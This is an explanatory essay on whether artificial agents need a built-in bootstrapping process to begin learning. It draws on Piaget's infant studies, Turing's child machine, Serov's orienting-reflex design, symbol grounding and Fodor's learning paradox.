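# Do artificial agents need a built-in bootstrapping algorithm to start cognitive growth?

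## What is being asked, and how did Piaget say thinking begins?

In research on machines that learn from their own experience, a bootstrapping algorithm is a built-in process meant to start learning at the machine's first moment, as distinct from the learning that follows. Whether an artificial agent needs one is a question for psychology as much as for engineering, because the best-known account of how a mind could grow from very little is the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget's account of human infancy, and many attempts to build an artificial infant borrow from it.

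Suppose an engineer switches on a robot that has a camera, touch sensors and motors, but no knowledge. The camera delivers a stream of numbers, and nothing in the stream marks which numbers represent the robot's own hand and which represent the table. The robot has no reason yet to send commands to its motors, and it can't learn what they do while it stays still. Something has to produce the first movements, and something has to change the robot based on the results. The engineer could write a special start-up routine for this, or an ordinary learning rule that runs from the first moment might be enough.

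### Turing's child machine

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) estimated that sixty programmers would need about fifty years to write a program that could pass for an adult in conversation, and looked for a quicker method. Turing argued that an adult mind is the product of its initial state at birth, its education and its other experience, and proposed writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it. Turing guessed that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped that the mechanism would be small enough to program easily. The experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, change it and try again. This is roughly how evolution works on hereditary material, except that an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause doesn't have to wait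 for a random mutation to fix it.

In Turing's simplest version of the mechanism, whatever the machine did shortly before a punishment signal becomes less likely to happen again, and whatever it did shortly before a reward becomes more likely. Turing had tried this on one machine and taught it a few things, but by a method too unorthodox to count as a real success. If a teacher communicates only through rewards and punishments, the pupil cannot receive more information than their total number allows, so Turing also wanted other channels, such as one for orders in a symbolic language. He thought it wise to include a random element too, because learning is a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher, and random trials suit a search with many acceptable answers. At the other extreme, he considered a machine with a complete system of logical inference built in and a store full of definitions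 and propositions, and he left the choice between the two open.

In the simple version, the random element produces behaviour and the reward rule changes it. Both can run for as long as the machine does, so neither is a start-up process.

In *Learning like a baby*, a survey of such programs, Guerin (2011) finds little work on the idea between Turing's paper and a simulated infant that the computer scientist Gary Drescher built in the late 1980s. Interest revived because AI researchers had trouble with common sense. Engineers who wrote everyday knowledge into programs by hand succeeded only in tightly constrained domains. Guerin reports the roboticist Rodney Brooks's diagnosis that an engineer's way of dividing up the world may not suit a machine with different sensors and motors, and may not even be how the engineer actually thinks. A machine that worked out its own concepts would avoid both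 problems, so researchers in this line try to put as little knowledge as they can into the starting state, meaning everything an agent has before its first experience.

The field of developmental robotics grew from this. Lungarella, Metta and colleagues (2003), in *Developmental robotics*, place it where robotics meets developmental psychology and neuroscience, and give it two aims: to test theories of development by building them into robots, and to use what is known about development to build better robots. The robots are meant to keep learning skills that their engineers never specified. The field has since become part of a larger one. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph by a team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, lists it among the technical foundations of machines that perceive and act in the physical world.

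### A reflex that needs practice

Piaget called the period from birth to about two years the sensorimotor stage, because the child knows the world through acting and sensing and cannot yet think about absent things. His evidence came mainly from his own three children, Jacqueline, Lucienne and Laurent, whom he and Valentine Piaget watched at home and sometimes tested with small improvised experiments. In *Origin of Intelligence in the Child*, first published in French in 1936, Piaget (1997) asks how a newborn's inherited reactions prepare it to use experience.

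The answer depends on the schema, a unit of knowledge that ties a situation to an action and its expected result. (Translators render Piaget's *schème* as either "schema" or "scheme".) Guerin's example is pulling a string to shake a rattle. This schema includes the sight and feel of the string, the grasping and pulling, and the expectation that the rattle will move and make a noise. Infants are born without this schema, but they have unconditioned reflexes, which are fixed, unlearned responses to a stimulus. For Piaget, these reflexes are the first schemas.

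Piaget followed sucking most closely. Laurent sucked his hand half an hour after birth, when it happened to brush his lips. On the second day he made sucking movements between meals, with nothing in his mouth. On the third, he began searching when the breast touched his lips, but on the wrong side as often as the right. At nine days he sucked his hand, a quilt and a woollen coverlet in turn. By twelve days he immediately searched on the side where his cheek had been touched. At twenty days he recognised the nipple and adjusted to it only when it touched the moist inner surface of his lips; four days later, a touch on the outside was enough. Hunger also affected his response, since at twenty-five days, when not very hungry, he ignored a touch on the middle of his cheek, but the next day, when very hungry, he turned to it every time.

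Piaget concludes that even a fully inherited reflex has to be used before it works properly, and that each use changes the next. This is already a kind of learning, though Piaget distinguishes it from conditioning, in which an outside signal such as a bell comes to trigger the reflex. In Laurent's case, the reflex's own trigger, something touching the lips, spread to more and more situations.

Piaget's evidence comes from three children. Ginsburg and Opper (2016), in *Infancy*, point out that the Piagets had no second observer and ran no statistical tests, but that independent investigators have generally reproduced the observations. They also question part of the feeding sequence. Newborns have a rooting reflex that turns the head towards a touch near the mouth, so Laurent may not have needed to learn his sideways turns. The upward and downward movements he added at about three and a half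 weeks are better evidence of learning.

### Assimilation and accommodation

Piaget explained all growth from this point on by two processes that always occur together. Assimilation is fitting new experience into an existing schema, as when Laurent treats a quilt as something to suck. Accommodation is the change in a schema when experience does not quite fit: a thumb needs different mouth movements from a breast. Piaget (1976), in *Piaget's Theory*, writes assimilation as

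T + I → AT + E

where T is the existing structure, I is what it takes in, E is what it leaves out, and A is a coefficient greater than 1 that stands for the strengthening of the structure. For thumb-sucking, T is the sucking schema, I is the thumb against the lips, AT is the schema after it has absorbed this new use, and E is everything about the thumb that makes no difference to sucking, its colour for instance. This is notation more than mathematics, since Piaget supplies no way to calculate A. But it makes one commitment plain. There is no assimilation without a T. A stimulus can produce a response only in an organism that already has a structure to receive it, and so no behaviour, however new, "constitutes an absolute beginning". Infants graft each one onto something earlier, and the chain ends in the reflexes.

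Piaget also needed to explain why the infant does anything at all. Ginsburg and Opper consider other explanations for Laurent's sucking between meals before giving Piaget's. Nothing was touching his lips. He sometimes did it soon after a feed, so hunger is an unlikely cause. And two days of life seem too short for sucking to have become pleasant through its association with milk. Piaget's explanation is what Ginsburg and Opper call functional assimilation, the tendency of an organism to exercise a structure it has, especially while the structure is still poorly formed. A related tendency, generalising assimilation, extends a schema to new objects. Ginsburg and Opper describe both as "energetic" because they get the newborn's behaviour started. Once behaviour has started, the infant also begins to tell objects apart, which Piaget calls recognitory assimilation. When hungry, for example, the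 infant takes the nipple and refuses the surrounding skin.

Functional assimilation is the part of Piaget's theory closest to a bootstrapping algorithm. It is also the least supported part, because Piaget inferred it by ruling out other explanations for one infant's behaviour.

### From reflexes to invention

The next step is the circular reaction, in which the infant repeats an action because of the effect it happened to produce. The early ones involve the infant's own body. For some weeks Laurent's hand had reached his mouth only by accident, but at one month and three days it returned there thirteen times in a row. Later ones involve outside objects. When Laurent was under three months old, Piaget tied a string from the boy's right hand to some celluloid balls with a rattle inside, hanging over the bassinet. The first shake frightened Laurent, but after two or three more he was swinging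 his right arm regularly while his left stayed almost still.

Piaget waited several days before deciding that Laurent was not merely excited. Pleasure at the noise could have made him wave his arms, which would have made more noise, but excitement would have moved both arms. Laurent also blinked before the rattle moved, as if he expected it, and when Piaget later moved the string to the left arm, Laurent swung that arm after the first accidental shake.

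Piaget divided the sensorimotor stage into six substages. The ages below come from Simply Psychology's *Sensorimotor Stage* and are only averages. Most of the behaviours come from *La psychologie de l'enfant* (1966), a short summary by Piaget and the psychologist Bärbel Inhelder.

| Substage | Age in months | What the infant does |
|---|---|---|
| Use of reflexes | 0–1 | Finds the nipple more surely after a few days of feeding |
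| Primary circular reactions | 1–4 | Brings the thumb to the mouth and sucks it, again and again |
| Secondary circular reactions | 4–8 | Pulls a cord that once happened to shake the rattles overhead |
| Coordination of schemas | 8–12 | Lifts a cushion in order to reach a toy underneath |
| Tertiary circular reactions | 12–18 | Discovers that pulling a rug brings the object on it closer |
| Mental combination | 18–24 | Stops before a barely open matchbox, opens and closes the mouth, then slides a finger into the gap |

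The child who pulls the cord has found a goal by accident and wants to reach it again. The child who lifts the cushion starts with a goal and then looks for a means, but only among actions already mastered. The child with the rug tries out new means, and the child with the matchbox seems to do at least some of this trying before moving a hand. Piaget explains all four cases by assimilation and accommodation, acting on increasingly rich schemas, without adding a new learning process.

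### What Piaget's newborn has

Piaget's newborn has reflexes for sucking and grasping. It cries, vocalises, looks at things and gets hungry, and it moves and holds its arms, head and trunk in characteristic ways. Its nervous system will keep maturing for years. It also tends to exercise, extend and adjust its schemas. Centre Jean Piaget's *La naissance de l'intelligence chez l'enfant*, a note on the 1936 book, separates the functional side of the theory, the regulated exchange between infant and object, from the structural side, the schemas. The functional side is there from the start and stays the same while the schemas change.

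In Piaget's account, the newborn has no concepts. He and Inhelder say explicitly that infants begin without permanent objects, space, time, causality or any awareness of a self. The infant's world consists of shifting pictures that appear and vanish. Later researchers credit young infants with considerably more knowledge of objects, a contrast Simply Psychology sums up as "Piaget says nothing; nativists say something." That summary is fair about knowledge of objects but would be badly wrong as a description of the whole starting state.

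By 1966 Piaget had also stopped treating the reflex as the ultimate starting point of development. He and Inhelder instead said that development begins with the spontaneous, rhythmic activity of the whole organism, from which reflexes separate out. Their example is the movement of frogs and related animals, in which an overall rhythm comes first and distinct, coordinated reflexes come later.

Rutkowska, in *Reassessing Piaget's Theory of Sensorimotor Intelligence*, complains that Piaget describes the mechanisms beneath infant action almost entirely in terms of behaviour. "Directing the glance", for example, names something an infant does but leaves out how its senses work or what connects them to its muscles. Engineers who want to build Piaget's newborn have to supply these details themselves, and two who supply them differently may give their machines very different starting states while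 both calling them Piagetian.

### Six parts of a starting state

Comparing such machines requires a record of what each one started with. A starting state can contain six kinds of thing. A source of random movement belongs with the learning rules because its purpose is to give them input.

| Part | Example | Piaget's newborn | Turing's simplest child machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | A camera and a jointed arm | Human senses and muscles | Any channel between teacher and pupil |
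| Reflexes | Closing the hand on whatever touches the palm | Sucking, grasping and others | None |
| Drives | Hunger | Hunger, and the tendency to exercise schemas | Reward and punishment signals |
| Learning rules | Repeating what came before a reward | Assimilation and accommodation | The reward rule, with a random element |
| Timetable | Blurred vision that sharpens with age | Maturation of the nervous system | None |
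| Knowledge | An expectation that hidden objects still exist | None | None |

The timetable is the easiest part to overlook. Lungarella and colleagues describe a hypothesis that poor eyesight helps a newborn, because a blurred image contains less information and so is less likely to overwhelm an immature brain. If that is right, a designer who gives a robot sharp vision from the start has removed something useful from its starting state. Designers can also add things without noticing. A program whose sensors signal "hand touching mouth" already contains a good deal of knowledge about hands and mouths, even if its designer lists none.

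### Three separate claims

Discussions of how cognitive growth starts tend to run together three claims of very different strength:

1. Something must be built in.
2. What is built in must include a separate process that starts learning.
3. That process is a set of reflexes.

Each claim goes further than the one before it. Turing's simplest machine fits the first and doesn't need the second. A robot with a start-up routine of random movements would fit the second but not the third. The proposal that cognitive growth starts with the orienting reflex requires all three. This reflex automatically turns attention to a new or unexpected stimulus.

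Piaget does not support all three claims. He certainly holds the first, since assimilation needs a structure to assimilate to. On the second, his theory points the other way. Functional assimilation starts behaviour, but the same tendency is still at work when a three-month-old shakes a rattle, and it remains a permanent part of how schemas operate rather than being replaced by another process. On the third, reflexes provide the first schemas, and so the material of early learning, but the tendency to use those schemas is what activates them.

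Each claim has to be judged separately because different findings would count against each. Only an agent that learned from an empty starting state could refute the first, and whether such an agent is even conceivable is largely a matter of logic. The second can be tested by experiment, and it fails if agents with only an ordinary learning rule begin to learn and keep going. The third fails if agents without reflexes start equally well, or if the reflexes turn out to be products of earlier learning. A robot that learns successfully from built-in reflexes shows only that reflexes were enough for that robot in that environment. Finding out whether it needed them requires running it again without them.

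## What would a built-in bootstrapping algorithm look like?

*Evolving Cognitive Architectures* (Serov, 2026) proposes that cognitive growth starts with the orienting reflex. Alexander Serov designs a control system for an agent that begins with no information about the world it will live in. He calls the moment when the agent's senses open "0-time", and the control system at that moment, which excludes the body, the "0-architecture".

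Serov's central hypothesis is that "some built-in algorithm" starts cognition at 0-time, and that unconditioned reflexes carry out this algorithm. In an earlier, shorter version, *Kernel Based Cognitive Architecture for Autonomous Agents* (2022), Serov described built-in algorithms that keep the agent alive through a set of survival reflexes and start it learning through the orienting reflex.

### Five components and an empty inner world

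The control system has five components. The perceptual component takes in data from the senses. The motor component controls the body and carries information between the other components. The intelligent component creates and stores models of the world. The emotional component estimates how strong a need is and how likely the agent is to satisfy it. The volitional component sets goals, allocates energy and coordinates the other components. Each component has a kernel, a core program that can send signals, add new elements to the component and change the connections between existing ones.

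Serov borrows terms from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who distinguished the part of the world an animal can perceive (the *Merkwelt*) from the part it can act on (the *Werkwelt*). The *Innenwelt*, the animal's inner representation of the world, lies between them. At 0-time the Innenwelt is empty. To fill it, the agent has to form symbols for what it perceives, symbols for what it does, and mappings between the two that suit its goals.

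The survival reflexes run directly between the perceptual, motor and emotional components, without involving the intelligent or volitional ones. A threat can therefore trigger a protective movement, a negative emotion or a distress signal such as crying. Serov doesn't list the reflexes a machine would need, because they depend on its body, function and surroundings. Too much danger can limit an agent's development. Serov's example is insects, whose harsh surroundings favour simple, fast models and make more complex ones useless. A designer who controls an agent's surroundings therefore has some control over how far it develops.

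Survival reflexes give the agent no reason to build models of harmless things. Serov therefore adds a second need, to interpret sensory input, and uses the orienting reflex to meet it.

### The circuit, signal by signal

The circuit Serov describes has four main parts. A simulator builds models of stimuli, and a comparator checks each incoming stimulus against them. A non-specific activation device responds to any stimulus, and an actuator carries out the orienting reflex.

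| Signal | Route | Effect | At the first moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Senses to activation device | Excites the device | Present |
| 2 | Senses to comparator | Delivers the stimulus for comparison | Present |
| 3 | Senses to simulator | Delivers the stimulus for modelling | Present |
| 4 | Simulator to comparator | Delivers the stored model | Absent |
| 5 | Comparator to actuator | Reports a mismatch and starts the reflex | Absent |
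| 6 | Simulator to activation device | Inhibits the device if a model of the stimulus exists | Absent |
| 7 | Activation device to actuator | Starts the reflex | Present |
| 8 | Simulator to a conditioned reflex | Ties a modelled stimulus to a learned response | Absent until a model exists |
| 9 | Actuator to simulator | Starts a longer analysis of the stimulus | Follows signal 7 |
| 10 | Actuator to senses | Changes the way the senses operate | Follows signal 7 |

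Suppose an agent with some experience hears a familiar tone. The simulator sends its model of the tone to the comparator, which finds a match and sends no signal. The simulator also inhibits the activation device, so the reflex doesn't start. If the tone is unfamiliar, the comparator signals a mismatch and the actuator starts the reflex. The senses change their mode of operation, and the simulator analyses the tone in more detail. If the tone turns out to be significant, the agent creates a new schema or links the tone to an existing one.

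A newborn agent has no models, so the simulator has nothing to send to the comparator, and the comparator can't signal a mismatch. But the simulator can't inhibit the activation device either, so the device starts the reflex itself. The reflex is on by default, and the agent learns to switch it off for one stimulus after another. This is the best idea in the proposal, because the circuit responds most readily when the agent knows least and needs no clock or start-up command.

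Serov describes signal 7 inconsistently. He calls it a deactivation signal in one passage, where the reflex starts when the signal is absent, but in another he says the activation device sends it to start the reflex. The table follows the second version, which fits the rest of the circuit. If the device sent a stop signal at 0-time, the reflex would be off when the newborn needed it.

### Where the circuit comes from

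Serov adapted the circuit from the work of the Russian psychophysiologist Evgeny Sokolov. Ivan Pavlov had noticed that an unexpected stimulus interrupts whatever an animal is doing, and called the response the "what-is-it" reflex. The animal turns its eyes and head and pricks up its ears, its heart slows, and its senses become more sensitive. In *Orienting Reflex Habituation*, Sokolov explains why this response fades, or habituates, when the stimulus is repeated. The brain builds a "neuronal model" of the stimulus's features, such as its intensity, colour, location and duration. It compares each new stimulus with the model, and the worse the match, the larger the reflex.

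A response could fade just because of fatigue. *The mechanism of dishabituation* gives two signs that rule this out. The first is a larger response to a changed stimulus. The second, called dishabituation, is a larger response to the old stimulus after the change than just before it.

Sokolov also describes how brain cells could do this. Cells in the cortex that each detect one feature send signals to "novelty detectors" in the hippocampus. Repeating a stimulus weakens the connections that carry its pattern of features, so the novelty detectors stop responding to it but still respond to others. The weakening depends on neighbouring granule cells, and when experimenters injected antibodies against these cells, the novelty detectors no longer habituated. Before any repetition, no connection has weakened, so by default every stimulus the feature detectors can register counts as new.

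Researchers agree much more about the facts of habituation than about its cause. Uribe-Bahamonde, Becerra and colleagues (2019), in *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation*, describe three competing theories and favour one by the psychologist Allan Wagner that has no comparator. In Wagner's theory, a stimulus activates a set of elements in memory, which then need time to recover, so fewer are available when the stimulus is repeated. In one simulation, the first presentation activated 80% of the elements, and a second presentation 32 time steps later produced a peak about half as high. *Context-Specific Habituation*, a review, describes another account, in which the response fades because nothing of consequence follows the stimulus.

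The default response doesn't depend on which theory is right, because in Wagner's theory, too, every element is available when a stimulus is first presented. Serov's comparator and mismatch signal depend on Sokolov's theory, at least as claims about animals, but an engineer could build them even if that theory turned out to be wrong.

### A numerical illustration

The numbers below are an invented illustration and come from neither Serov nor Sokolov. Suppose the activation device would produce a response of 1 to any stimulus if nothing inhibited it. The agent hears the same tone several times, and each time the strength of its model closes half of the remaining gap to 1. The response to a stimulus is then

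response = 1 − (similarity to the tone × strength of the model)

where similarity runs from 0, for a stimulus with nothing in common with the tone, to 1, for the tone itself.

| Stimulus | Similarity | Strength of model | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone, first time | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tone, second time | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tone, third time | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Tone, fourth time | 1 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
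| Tone, fifth time | 1 | 0.9375 | 0.0625 |
| Slightly higher tone, instead of the fifth | 0.8 | 0.9375 | 0.25 |
| Light, instead of the fifth | 0 | 0.9375 | 1 |

The response halves each time the tone repeats, an exponential decline that often occurs in real habituation. A light brings back the full response, while a slightly higher tone brings back a quarter of it. The formula doesn't reproduce dishabituation, because nothing in it would revive the response to the old tone after the light.

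The response to the higher tone depends on its similarity to the first tone, set here at 0.8. If the similarity were 0.2, the response would be 0.8125, almost as large as for the light. So whoever chooses the similarity measure decides what the agent will find new.

### Why Serov allows no built-in meanings

Serov starts the agent with an empty simulator rather than ready-made models because of the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad formulated in 1990. The problem is how an agent's internal symbols can get their meaning without a designer supplying it. Harnad compared a computer to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads only to more symbols, never to things in the world.

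Serov considers this a practical limit as well as a philosophical one. An agent that starts with a fixed alphabet of symbols can only divide its experience into those symbols. A neural network that learns from photographs of one chosen kind of object is similarly limited, because whoever chose the photographs has already decided what it will find. Serov also dismisses the transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models, on the grounds that it can't work without a basic set of symbols. Serov objects to the program behind Drescher's simulated infant because, on Serov's reading, the programmer must define the first situations, actions and results.

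In *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2005), the philosophers Taddeo and Floridi give a strict version of this demand, which they call the zero semantical commitment condition. The agent may not start with any semantic resources, that is, resources that already involve meaning, and nobody who has such resources may load them in from outside. The agent may have other abilities, such as computing, sensing and moving.

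Taddeo and Floridi tested eight proposed solutions against the condition and found that none met it. One used neural networks to sort camera images into categories. If a trainer corrects the network, the trainer supplies the meaning. A network without a trainer still needs built-in biases and feature detectors, which Taddeo and Floridi also counted as semantic resources. Another program, CLARION, learned by trial and error from rewards, but its programmer had decided what counted as success. They also rejected a robot that plotted its distance from objects against time, because it hadn't worked out for itself how to read a graph.

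### Two earlier designs

The idea of a program that starts at a robot's "birth" is older than Serov's proposal. In *Autonomous Mental Development by Robots and Animals* (2001), Weng, McClelland and colleagues proposed that engineers write a single developmental program instead of a separate program for each task. The programmer doesn't know which tasks the robot will face, so the program has to form its own representations of them. It learns while the robot acts, and builds complex skills on simpler ones. As evidence that general developmental principles exist, they cite experiments on ferrets. When researchers routed the nerves from a young ferret's eyes into its hearing pathway, the part of the brain that normally processes sound developed visual representations, and the animal learned to use them to see.

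Their robot, SAIL, learned to find its way along corridors after a person pushed it through similar ones. It also learned to recognise and reach for toys after people showed it the toys and guided its hand. When it explored by itself, a person pressed a "good" or "bad" button to encourage or discourage what it did. This makes SAIL a descendant of Turing's child machine, and it would fail Taddeo and Floridi's condition for the same reason as CLARION.

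*Bringing up robot* (Blank, Kumar and colleagues, 2005) proposes a robot that would, when finished, learn without a teacher. The design starts with Level 0, a set of built-in reflexes that make the robot wander and avoid obstacles. These movements produce sensor data for Level 1, where a developmental algorithm groups similar readings into categories (abstraction) and learns to predict which category will come next (anticipation). Once Level 1 can predict well, its commands take priority over the reflexes. Level 2 then applies the same algorithm to the sequences Level 1 has found, and each higher level does the same with the level below it. Motivation is supposed to drive the process by steering the robot away from situations that are too predictable or too chaotic, but the team had not yet worked out how.

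They tested two parts of the design on a simulated wheeled robot. One experiment addressed a common weakness of neural networks, which can lose what they learned earlier after a long run of similar inputs. The team added a "governor" that saved a situation for training only when it differed in kind from the one before. They used recordings of a teacher program to train ten networks with the governor and ten without it to follow walls through two connected rooms. Eight of the networks with the governor succeeded, compared with two of those without it.

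In the second experiment, the robot wandered for 5,000 time steps under a built-in obstacle-avoiding behaviour. The team formed categories from the recorded camera and sonar readings, then trained a network to steer towards either of two goals using only those categories. The network succeeded even from new starting directions and with noise in the sensors. Here too, people provided the training examples, by driving the robot along ten paths to each goal.

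The governor experiment is the closest thing to evidence for Serov's mechanism, since the governor, like the orienting reflex, makes the agent learn from change and ignore repetition. The experiment supports the idea that such a mechanism helps learning, but doesn't show that it can start learning, because the teacher program had already produced all the movements.

| Part of the starting state | Serov's 0-architecture | Blank and colleagues | Weng and colleagues' SAIL |
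|---|---|---|---|
| Body | Not specified | Simulated wheeled robot with sonar and, in one experiment, a camera | Mobile robot with two cameras and a hand |
| Reflexes | Survival reflexes and the orienting reflex | Wandering and avoiding obstacles | None described |
| Drives | Survival, and a need to interpret perception | A balance between boredom and chaos, planned but not built | A person's "good" and "bad" buttons |
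| Learning rules | Creating and changing schemas, by rules not specified | Abstraction and anticipation | The developmental program |
| Timetable | None | Each level waits until the one below is predictable | None described |
| Knowledge | None, by Serov's account | None listed | None about particular tasks |

Level 0 comes closest to a bootstrapping algorithm in the strict sense, because it provides the first movements and learned behaviour then replaces it. Weng's developmental program starts at birth but is itself the learning process and runs for the robot's whole life. Serov's orienting reflex falls between the two. It is separate from the creation of schemas, but learned behaviour never permanently replaces it. An adult agent that met a completely unfamiliar stimulus would respond through the same default route as a newborn, and the first moment is special only because the simulator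 is empty.

### Do similarity and value already bring in meaning?

Serov reports no robot experiment or simulation and gives no equations for the circuit. In the paper's conclusion, Serov nevertheless treats it as established that the orienting reflex starts cognitive development automatically. The description supports only the narrower claim that a circuit like this would produce an orienting response at the first moment. For learning to follow, the agent has to recognise when a stimulus is the same as before and judge which stimuli are significant, and Serov doesn't explain how it does either.

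A camera almost never delivers exactly the same numbers twice, so if the comparator required an exact match, every stimulus would count as new and the reflex would never fade. If it accepted very loose matches, the reflex would fade after the first few stimuli, and the agent would soon stop noticing anything. The agent therefore needs a useful tolerance from the second stimulus onwards, before it has had much chance to learn one.

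Sokolov attributes much of this work in animals to the feature detectors. Learning can refine the measure later. In *The orienting reflex to changes in a conceptual stimulus dimension*, Yaremko, Blair and Leckart showed 48 people a series of numbers in order and then one out of sequence. The further the number was from its place in the sequence, the larger their skin response. Responding this way requires knowing how to count, so a newborn must start with a cruder measure.

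Blank and colleagues had to choose how their mapping method would measure similarity, and they used the straight-line distance between two lists of numbers. In the governor, the robot formed its own categories, an average of 87 for two small rooms, but their number depended heavily on a few settings. The team used the settings that gave the most reliable results for wall-following, so people had tuned how finely the robot divided the world to suit a task they had chosen.

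Whether this counts as building in meaning depends on which of Taddeo and Floridi's papers one applies. In 2005 they counted built-in biases and feature detectors as semantic resources, which would rule out Serov's comparator. Their 2007 paper, *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem*, proposes a solution that relies on built-in similarity. Their imaginary robot attaches symbols to its own internal states, and its hardware is too coarse to distinguish some of these states, so left turns of 30 and 15 degrees get the same symbol. They argue that this coarseness is a fact about the robot's body, like a sunflower's sensitivity to blue light, and involves no meaning. By that standard, Serov's comparator passes if its tolerance comes from the limits of its sensors. It is harder to defend if an engineer adjusts the tolerance until the robot finds the categories the engineer wanted.

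Significance is a bigger problem for Serov. Taddeo and Floridi considered the objection that their robot would need semantic criteria to decide which symbols to store, and answered that it stores them without choosing among them. This answer doesn't work for Serov's agent, which changes its inner world only after finding a stimulus significant. The emotional component would naturally make that judgement, but it uses experience to estimate whether the agent can satisfy a need, and at 0-time the agent has no past experience. That leaves the needs themselves, which have to be built in. Serov suggests that simulating the joint evolution of several kinds of agent could produce the built-in schemas, but in 2005 Taddeo and Floridi had already objected that in artificial evolution the programmer chooses the standard of fitness.

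The condition itself may be at fault. Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, argues that no system can meet it, including Taddeo and Floridi's own. To use a symbol with a meaning, a system must be able to use it rightly or wrongly, and nothing can be right or wrong for a system without goals. A robot without goals therefore has no meanings, like the sunflower. If it has goals, they were either there from the start or supplied by someone, and the condition appears to forbid both.

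Müller also points out that goals are not enough for meaning, since plants and single-celled organisms have goals but no symbols. So a built-in scale of value would not in itself give the agent the meaning of any symbol, and neither would a built-in measure of similarity. Serov could therefore keep the claim that the agent starts without meanings, but not the stronger claim that nothing in it determines in advance which meanings it can form. The record of the agent's starting state should list the measure of similarity among the learning rules and the scale of value among the drives, and anyone who tried to build the 0-architecture would have to supply both.

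## Does logic require that something be built in?

The built-in parts Serov's agent needs could be specific to its design, but two older arguments apply to any learner. One, from the American philosopher Jerry Fodor, concerns the concepts a learner uses to frame its guesses. The other, from computer scientists, concerns the choice a learner faces when several guesses fit the same evidence.

### Fodor's learning paradox

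Fodor put his argument to Piaget in person in October 1975, when Piaget and the linguist Noam Chomsky met at Royaumont Abbey in France for a four-day debate about what children are born with. Chomsky believed that children inherit a fixed core of linguistic structure. The organiser, Piattelli-Palmarini, recalls that Piaget opened by claiming that only the functioning of intelligence is hereditary. In *Discussion*, Papert (1980) quotes Piaget's view that the fixed core doesn't have to be innate, because "sensorimotor intelligence is sufficient".

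Fodor thought that no learning process could do what Piaget wanted. Niyogi and Snedeker (2005), in *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition*, a symposium transcript, record Fodor's own summary of the argument thirty years later:

1. Learning a concept means forming hypotheses about it and testing them.
2. Nobody can learn a primitive concept (one with no definition in terms of other concepts) in this way, because stating the hypothesis already requires the concept.
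3. Most concepts are primitive.

It follows that people don't learn most of their concepts.

*The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) illustrates the first two steps with a standard laboratory task. A learner sees various objects, hears that some are "daxes", and has to work out what the word means. The learner has concepts such as SMALL, RED and CIRCLE, and can combine them with AND, OR and NOT. After enough examples, it settles on SMALL OR RED. In Fodor's view, it has only discovered which of the thoughts it could already form goes with the word. If the daxes had been the magnetic objects and the learner couldn't build MAGNETIC from its concepts, no number of examples would have helped. Neural networks are limited in the same way, since training selects the strengths of the connections, but the network's design determines which functions it can compute at all.

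The third step is notorious because it implies that even the concept CARBURETTOR is unlearned. By 2005 Fodor had decided that the argument worked without it. BACHELOR has a definition, but to test the hypothesis that it means UNMARRIED MAN, a learner must be able to think about unmarried men, and for Fodor anyone who can do that already has the concept. He concluded that nobody learns definable concepts either. Fodor added that "unlearned" doesn't mean "innate", since a creature could acquire a concept without testing hypotheses, for example by imprinting, as when a duckling fixes on its mother.

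That leaves much room for a small starting state, and Fodor himself doubted the conclusion from the beginning. Allen and Bickhard (2013), in *Stepping off the pendulum*, quote his admission at Royaumont that he was "inclined to think that the argument has to be wrong". He suspected there must be a kind of learning quite unlike any psychologists had imagined.

### Where the premises fail

The first premise is false of many animals. Carey (2014), in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, describes how the indigo bunting, a migratory songbird, finds north. A nestling watches the night sky turn, and a specialised mechanism finds the centre of rotation and stores the pattern of stars around it, without comparing one hypothesis with another. When experimenters raised nestlings in a planetarium whose sky turned around a different point, the birds later used that point as north.

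Rule and Piantadosi reply that the bird may already have a concept of the north star and only find out where it is. Carey concedes that the bird's representation is closer to perception than to thought, but argues that people acquire real concepts almost as directly. Someone who sees a kangaroo for the first time forms the concept "same kind of animal as that", which is not defined in terms of older concepts. Margolis and Laurence also hold that there are several ways to learn new primitives, in *Beyond the building blocks model* (2011).

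These examples leave room for learning by assuming a starting state with fewer concepts but more machinery. The bunting can skip hypothesis testing because natural selection has given it a mechanism that looks for one thing in one place. The kangaroo example assumes a learner that already sorts objects into kinds and expects members of a kind to share hidden causes.

Rule and Piantadosi challenge the argument differently. Some very simple systems are Turing-universal, meaning that they can carry out any computation that any computer can. One of them, Rule 110, consists of a row of black and white squares and eight rules for updating them. Another has just two basic symbols, S and K, each with a rule for rewriting expressions that contain it. If concepts are computations, a mind that starts with such a system can already express every possible concept. Fodor would then be right that learning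 can't increase what a mind can express, but the mind could still learn by finding particular concepts, just as programmers have to find programs that a computer's instruction set can already express.

Turing had noticed the same puzzle in 1950. A complete set of rules for a learning machine must specify how it will react to anything that could happen to it, so how can those rules change? Turing answered that the basic rules stay fixed, while learning changes other rules, "claiming only an ephemeral validity".

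Because real minds also have limited memory, learning can extend what they can express. Suppose a mind can combine at most five symbols at a time, so it can't express a concept that needs six. If it learns two useful combinations of three symbols and names each one, it can express the six-symbol concept by joining the two names. Fodor accepted that such limits exist but set them aside as theoretically uninteresting. They matter a great deal to anyone building an agent, because every actual agent has them.

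Rule and Piantadosi's evidence that human minds are universal comes largely from adults who learn programming languages and reason about them, so it is weak evidence about newborns. An engineer, however, can make a robot universal from the start by building in a few rules. That would answer Fodor's worry about expressive power, though the robot would still need some way to search through the concepts it could express.

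### Piaget's reply, and a bootstrap for number

Allen and Bickhard quote Seymour Papert, a mathematician and AI researcher who took part in the debate, as saying that the issue was how much has to be built in and what kind, "not whether something has to be there from the beginning". If Piaget is right that the newborn has organised actions but no concepts, Fodor's second premise doesn't apply at the start, because the infant has no hypotheses to state. Fodor counted Piaget's theory as an example of acquiring concepts without learning them, so he and Piaget disagreed more about what "learning" means than about the infant.

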